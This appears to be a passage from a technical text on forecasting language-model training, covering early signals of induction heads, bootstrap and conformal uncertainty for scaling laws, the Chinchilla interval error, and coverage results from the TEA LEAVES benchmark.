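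Howe's experiments on induction are the most complete test of an early signal. Induction depends on a component that forms earlier, the previous-token head, which attends from each token to the one before it. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, with identical settings but different seeds. Each acquired induction abruptly, somewhere between steps 5,650 and 7,400. The previous-token head formed about 975 steps earlier, and the order in which the runs formed it almost perfectly matched the order in which they acquired induction (rank correlation 0.977).

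The training loss ranked the runs equally well but typically gave only 50 steps of warning, so it detected the jump as it was happening. The small gains in copying ability before the jump were almost uncorrelated with its timing (−0.03), so on this task a continuous score of the ability could not replace the internal signal.

Howe then fixed a rule that forecast that the jump would come 825 to 1,125 steps after the signal, and applied it to new runs. It was right for 10 of 10 wider models and 9 of 10 models trained on a different language. It gave no false alarms in runs where induction could not develop, either because the text never repeated itself or because the network had only one layer.

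The rule failed in two further tests. The first used a language where looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The head formed in all 10 runs that could not develop induction, giving a false alarm each time. Requiring a small gain in copying ability at the same time removed these false alarms. In the second test, halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between signal and jump, so the fixed interval of 300 steps no longer held.

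A rule based on proportions worked better. It predicts that the jump will come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal, and the jump fell in that range in all five runs at a new learning rate. But the rule is far less precise. For a signal at step 5,500, the range is about 1,375 steps, almost as wide as the 1,750-step span that contained all 30 of the original jumps.

Howe tested only one ability, in small models, and its precursor was already known. Most abilities that developers want to forecast have no known precursor. A company training a large model also usually has only one run to observe and no comparison runs in which the ability cannot form, so it has no way to measure how often a precursor gives a false alarm.

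## How the uncertainty of a forecast is measured

A forecast of 2.40 for a final loss needs a range around it. The forecast is good enough to choose between two designs whose losses differ by 2% if the loss will almost certainly end between 2.39 and 2.41, but not if it could end anywhere from 2.2 to 2.6. A prediction interval is a range meant to contain the outcome with a stated probability, such as 90%. Coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their intervals, and the intervals are well calibrated if coverage matches the stated probability. One run isn't enough to check calibration, because even well-calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten.

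### Five sources of error

A forecast can miss for five reasons:

- Noise in the readings. Each reading averages the loss over a limited sample of text, so it jumps around the run's underlying curve.
- Variation between seeds. Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds end at slightly different losses.
- Uncertain parameters. Many combinations of floor and exponent fit the same readings, as in the three-reading example, where moving one reading by 0.01 moved the floor by 0.04.
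- A wrong curve family. The forecaster may have fitted a power law to a curve that is really a sigmoid.
- A change of regime after the prefix. The run becomes unstable, starts to overfit or reaches a break.

How much each of these matters depends on which run is being forecast. If the run is already under way, its prefix reflects part of the seed's effect, so only later differences between seeds add uncertainty. If the run has not started, all the variation between seeds contributes to the uncertainty.

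Each method of measuring uncertainty covers some of the sources:

| Method | Reading noise | Seeds | Parameters | Curve family | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap refits | Only its effect on the fit | Only their effect on the fit, if the data include many runs | Yes | No | No |
| Repeated full runs | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only if a repeat shows it |
| Bayesian posterior | Yes | Only if the model includes them | Yes | Only families in the prior | Only if the prior allows it |
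| Comparing families and fitting windows | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Conformal band | Yes | Yes, if calibrated on many runs | Yes | Yes, over the distances tested | Only if calibration runs show it |
| Test on a held-out later part | Yes | Not from a single run | Yes | Yes, over the distance tested | Only if it falls in that part |

### Refitting the curve to resampled data

The bootstrap estimates how much a fit would change with new data by drawing repeatedly from the data at hand:

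1. From n data points, draw n at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some points will appear more than once, and in a large data set about 37% will not appear at all.
2. Fit the curve to this resample, starting the search from scratch.
3. Record the forecast at the point of interest.
4. Repeat the first three steps, for example 200 times.
5. Sort the forecasts. With 200 of them, leaving out the five lowest and five highest gives a 95% interval.

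Resampling needs more than a few readings. With three, only 22% of resamples contain all three, and the rest have too few distinct readings to determine the curve's floor, amplitude and exponent.

An interval made by refitting a law to resampled runs also leaves out errors that every refit shares. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) proposed a scaling law for training that repeats its data and compared it with older laws. One test used small networks that classify handwritten digits, and some of the networks saw the same few images thousands of times. Bryant and Liu fitted the Hoffmann law to the runs that used less compute and tested it on those that used the most. Over 200 refits, the typical error in the logarithm of the loss was 0.331, with a 95% interval of 0.328 to 0.334, so nearly every refit was typically off by a factor of about 1.4. The Hoffmann law cannot describe overfitting,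 and resampling the same runs more times would not have widened the interval to reflect that.

Parameter uncertainty also grows with distance. Zhao and Ren illustrate this with simulated pilot runs and a fixed floor. An error in the exponent changes the forecast gap by a factor that depends on the logarithm of the extrapolation ratio. A standard error of 0.01 in the exponent adds an uncertainty of about 2.3% to the gap at 10 times the compute and about 7% at 1,000 times. Zhao and Ren note that estimating the floor adds more uncertainty, which is linked to that of the amplitude and exponent. A band calculated with a fixed floor is therefore too narrow when the floor is unknown.

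### A range for the curve and a range for a new run

A bootstrap interval gives a range for the fitted curve, but developers usually want a range for the next run, which will not match the curve exactly even if the curve is right.

Suppose the fitted curve has a standard error of 0.01 at the forecast point, and runs with the same settings scatter around their average with a standard deviation of 0.02. If both errors are normal and independent, the 95% ranges are

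curve: ± 1.96 × 0.01 = ± 0.020

new run: ± 1.96 × √(0.01² + 0.02²) = ± 0.044

If the curve's range were used for a new run, it would contain the outcome about 62% of the time instead of 95%. More pilot runs would make this mistake worse. With four times as many, the curve's standard error would fall to 0.005 and its range to ± 0.010, but the range for a new run would only fall to ± 0.040. The curve's range would then contain just 37% of new runs.

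Bryant and Liu do not use a bootstrap band to predict a new observation because the band measures the spread of the fit. That spread shrinks as runs accumulate, but the scatter of new runs and any consistent error from using the wrong law remain.

Estimating the scatter takes repeated runs, which are expensive and therefore rare. In the published data on repeated text that Bryant and Liu reused, 214 of the 232 combinations of model size, data and training length had only one run, and the other 18 had between 2 and 17. Repeats typically differed by 0.027, but in three of the 18 they differed by 0.17 to 0.36. Luo and colleagues had found a difference of only about 0.001 between seeds, so the scatter measured in one set-up is a poor guide to the scatter in another.

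A few repeated runs also give only a very rough estimate of how much results vary. The 0.02 margin for reinforcement learning ceilings is based on three runs. If results are normally distributed, a 95% range for a fourth run is the mean of the first three plus or minus 5 times their standard deviation. With ten runs, the multiplier falls to 2.4.

### Why a thousand readings are not a thousand trials

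Neighbouring readings in a run's log come from almost the same network, so their errors are correlated. If an unlucky stretch of training leaves the loss 0.01 too high at step 10,000, it will probably still be too high at step 10,100. A log can contain thousands of readings, and treating them as independent makes the fitted parameters look more certain than they are.

A simple model shows the size of the effect. If each reading's error has a correlation ρ with the one before, and the correlation fades by the same factor at each further step, then n readings determine an average about as well as

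n (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

independent ones. With 1,000 readings and ρ at 0.98, that is about 10. A standard error that ignores the correlation is then too small by a factor of 10. Logging more often adds readings but also raises ρ, so it adds little information. A seed's effect on the whole curve doesn't average out within the run at all.

Cooldown branches from one long run have the same problem. Barseghyan, Vanyan and colleagues (2026), in *Data Density Scaling Laws for Image Self-Distillation*, trained image models for budgets of up to 400 million image presentations. Runs with different budgets shared their early training and separated only for the final cooldown. Bryant and Liu took 300 final losses in the same way from 30 long runs of small language models. A bootstrap that resamples individual losses treats all 300 as independent, although only 30 networks were trained independently. If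 the ten losses from each run shared all their error, the bootstrap interval would be too narrow by a factor of √10, or about 3.2.

The remedy is to resample whole runs, keeping together everything that shares a trajectory. In TEA LEAVES, the benchmark for forecasting training runs in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, Zhao, Li and colleagues group pretraining and fine-tuning runs that continue, restart or branch from one another, then resample the groups. This can considerably reduce the amount of evidence. In one part of the benchmark, 70 pairs of fine-tuning runs belonged to only 20 groups.

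Bootstrap resamples are not independent trials. Bryant and Liu compared their law with others by refitting each pair to the same 200 resamples and counting how often theirs had the lower error. In one comparison it did so 62% of the time, which they called significant at the 0.001 level using a test that treats the 200 results like coin tosses. But a forecaster can draw any number of resamples from the same runs, and with 2,000, a share of 54% would pass the same test. The 62% is a useful measure of how much the ranking depends on the choice of runs, but the significance level does not measure this.

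### The Chinchilla interval

The best-known mistake of this kind is in the 2022 paper that introduced the Hoffmann law, often called the Chinchilla law after the paper's model. Hoffmann and colleagues used the law to show that the best model size grows with the compute budget C in proportion to C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and α and β are the exponents for model size and data. They reported an interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455.

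*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) refitted the law to about 240 of the original runs and found a standard error of 0.018. That gives an 80% interval about 0.046 wide, nearly 50 times the width originally reported. Since the width shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, matching the reported precision would take roughly 2,100 times as many runs. The paper puts the total at 600,000, though multiplying its own figures gives about 510,000, and either number is far more than anyone had trained.

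The fault was that the optimizer stopped too early on each bootstrap resample, so the parameters barely moved from their starting values. When this happens, the 200 or 2,000 fits are nearly identical, and their spread depends more on the optimizer's stopping rule than on the data.

A later paper, *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026), supports this account. It recovered the data from the published figure and found an interval about 0.045 wide. It reproduced the narrow interval when it started each refit from the single best fit to all the data, a common way to save time. It also notes that the original authors acknowledged the problem.

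The correction did not change the main conclusion, that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. The 2026 estimate of a is about 0.50, which agrees with that conclusion but lies well outside the reported interval. A planner extrapolating to 1,000 times the compute would get a 0.7% range in the best model size from an interval 0.001 wide in a, and a 37% range from one 0.046 wide.

### Posteriors and rival curves

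A Bayesian posterior can account for more sources of uncertainty than a bootstrap because it can include both measurement noise and several curve families. Domhan and colleagues sampled posteriors that include both, and LC-PFN approximates them. If real learning curves were random draws from the prior, an 80% range from the exact posterior would contain 80% of outcomes. But real curves can fall outside the prior, as some from NAS-Bench-201 did, so we can only tell how far to trust the stated probability by comparing forecasts with finished runs.

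A simpler check is to fit several families of curves, or one family to several stretches of the prefix, and see how far the forecasts differ. The power law fitted to the long reinforcement learning run failed this check because its ceiling depended heavily on where the fit began. Agreement between forecasts is weaker evidence than disagreement, because all the curves may share a fault. For example, five formulas that ignore the learning rate can agree closely and all fail to predict the effect of the cooldown.

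The quality of the fit often isn't enough to decide which family of curves to trust. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* compares power laws with exponentials on small transformers trained to predict random walks on a graph. The exponential's mean squared error was about 24 times the power law's for loss against data and about 7 times for loss against model size. This is good evidence against the exponential within the fitted range, but it doesn't show that the power law will continue beyond it.

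In one of Bryant and Liu's tests, the formula that fit the data better gave a worse forecast. The test used small language models trained on simple stories (the TinyStories data). On the runs used for the fit, Bryant and Liu's law had a typical error of 0.076 in log loss, compared with 0.085 for the 2023 formula of Muennighoff and colleagues. On held-out runs with the most compute, the error was 0.183 for Bryant and Liu's law and 0.079 for the 2023 formula.

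Zhao and Ren recommend holding out some of the larger pilot runs to test the forecast. A forecaster can apply the same test within a run by fitting a curve to the first half of the prefix and comparing its forecast with the second half. The error includes the effects of noise, uncertain parameters and a wrong choice of curve family, but only over the distance tested. A forecaster who tries ten families and keeps the one with the smallest error should expect a larger error next time, because the small error was partly luck.

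### Conformal bands

Conformal prediction turns many such misses into a range. It doesn't need to know why the law missed, only how large the misses were. Bryant and Liu's procedure for a scaling curve has seven steps:

1. Sort the finished runs along the direction of extrapolation, for example from least to most compute.
2. Cut the sorted list at 40%.
3. Fit the law to the runs below the cut.
4. Divide the runs above the cut into slices of 10%.
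5. Predict the loss of every run in every slice.
6. Record each error as the logarithm of the predicted loss minus the logarithm of the real loss.
7. Move the cut up by 5% and repeat steps 3 to 6, until the cut passes 85%.

For a 90% band, the forecaster then sorts the errors and finds the two values that leave 5% of them on each side. With 199 errors these are the 10th and the 190th. Suppose they are −0.02 and 0.05, and the law fitted to all the runs forecasts a loss of 2.00 for a new one. The band is

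2.00 × e^(−0.05) to 2.00 × e^(0.02), or 1.90 to 2.04

It extends further down than up because the law's larger errors were forecasts that were too high.

The theory behind the method requires exchangeability, meaning that the error of the new forecast is equally likely to fall at any rank among the recorded errors. If this holds, a 90% band contains the outcome at least 90% of the time, even if the law is wrong. If the calibration runs were chosen at random instead of from those with the most compute, most would lie between fitted runs, and predicting those is a different task from predicting a run beyond them. On the TinyStories data, Bryant and Liu's law had a typical error of 0.076 on randomly chosen runs and 0.183 on those with the most compute, so a band based on the random runs would have been less than half as wide as needed. On the published data with repeated text, the random runs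 had the larger error, at 0.130 compared with 0.060 for the runs with the most compute.

Sorting by compute makes the calibration errors more like the new forecast's error, but not fully exchangeable with it. The new run uses more compute than all the others, and a forecast at 100 times the largest compute gets the same percentage range as one at twice the largest, although parameter uncertainty grows with the distance extrapolated. Many of the errors also come from the same runs. With 200 runs, the procedure records 750 errors from only 120 of them, and the 30 most expensive runs contribute 300 of those errors. Bryant and Liu plot their bands but do not report what share of held-out runs fell inside, so the actual coverage is unknown.

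The method can also be adapted to forecasting the rest of a single run. A forecaster would take finished runs of the same kind, cut each at the same fraction of its length, forecast the endings and record one error per run. A 90% band with 5% on each side requires at least 19 independent runs. Many cuts of one curve would count as only one trial, because the errors would all come from the same run.

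### How often stated ranges contained the outcome

TEA LEAVES measures coverage on 682 real runs from pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A forecaster sees the first 20% of a run and gives three values for each of eight later points: a median, a low value that the outcome should fall below 10% of the time, and a high value that it should fall below 90% of the time, so the range from low to high should contain 80% of outcomes.

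On the reinforcement learning runs, the ranges from GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model, contained 85% of the true values. Those from Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 69%, with a 95% interval of 64% to 74%. Gemini's ranges missed partly because they were in the wrong place, as it predicted that rewards would keep rising. In 49% of its forecasts, the median went outside the values the run ever reached, compared with 22% for GPT-5.6 Sol. FT-PFN, a later network of the same type as LC-PFN, gave ranges that were too narrow, though Zhao and colleagues don't give a figure for this.

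Zhao and colleagues also trained a small language model on public logs to forecast runs. When the model wrote its low, median and high values as text, the ranges from low to high contained 89% to 93% of outcomes, more than the intended 80%. If the errors were normally distributed and centred on zero, these ranges would be about 25% to 40% too wide. In an early-stopping rule, they would keep weak trials running too long. Zhao and colleagues then added a separate output for the quantiles and trained it with the pinball loss. For the high value, this loss is 0.9 per unit of error when the outcome is above it and 0.1 when the outcome is below, so the expected loss is minimized when 10% of outcomes are above. Coverage fell to 79%, but the error of the median forecasts rose by between 4% and 17%.

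Methods with accurate medians don't always give good ranges. Zhao and colleagues ranked 12 or 13 methods by the error of their medians and again by a score for all three values. On average, about 84% of pairs of methods were in the same order in both rankings, but on one group of fine-tuning runs only about 63% were.

Coverage per point is also easy to mistake for coverage of the whole curve. If each of eight ranges contains its outcome 80% of the time, the curve stays inside all eight at most 80% of the time. If the misses were independent, it would do so only 17% of the time. Misses on the same curve tend to occur together, so the true figure is probably between the two.

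### Changes that leave no trace in the prefix

The main TEA LEAVES tests include only runs that finished, so these coverage figures exclude failed runs. In a separate test, Zhao and colleagues mixed 100 failed runs with 200 similar healthy ones and allowed each monitor one false alarm for every five healthy runs. The best monitor caught 41% of the failures in advance, and the language models caught 22% to 36%. These figures exclude a monitor that applied a simple threshold to a quantity also used to label 38 of the failures. In another test, on the stretch just before a failure, LC-PFN did no better than guessing.

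Some later changes can't affect the prefix. Zhao and colleagues trained 72 small language models and, in half of them, froze part of the network after the first 20% of training. Freezing raised the final loss by 0.116. Any method that uses only the prefix must forecast the same range whether or not part of the network is later frozen, just as no fit can detect a sharp break far beyond the data. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also given a description of the freeze, forecast an increase of 0.098.

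To account for failures, a forecaster needs to know how often they happen. If one run in ten fails and ends outside its forecast range, a method with 80% coverage on healthy runs has only 72% coverage overall. The forecaster has to estimate the failure rate from the records of other runs, including those that never finished.
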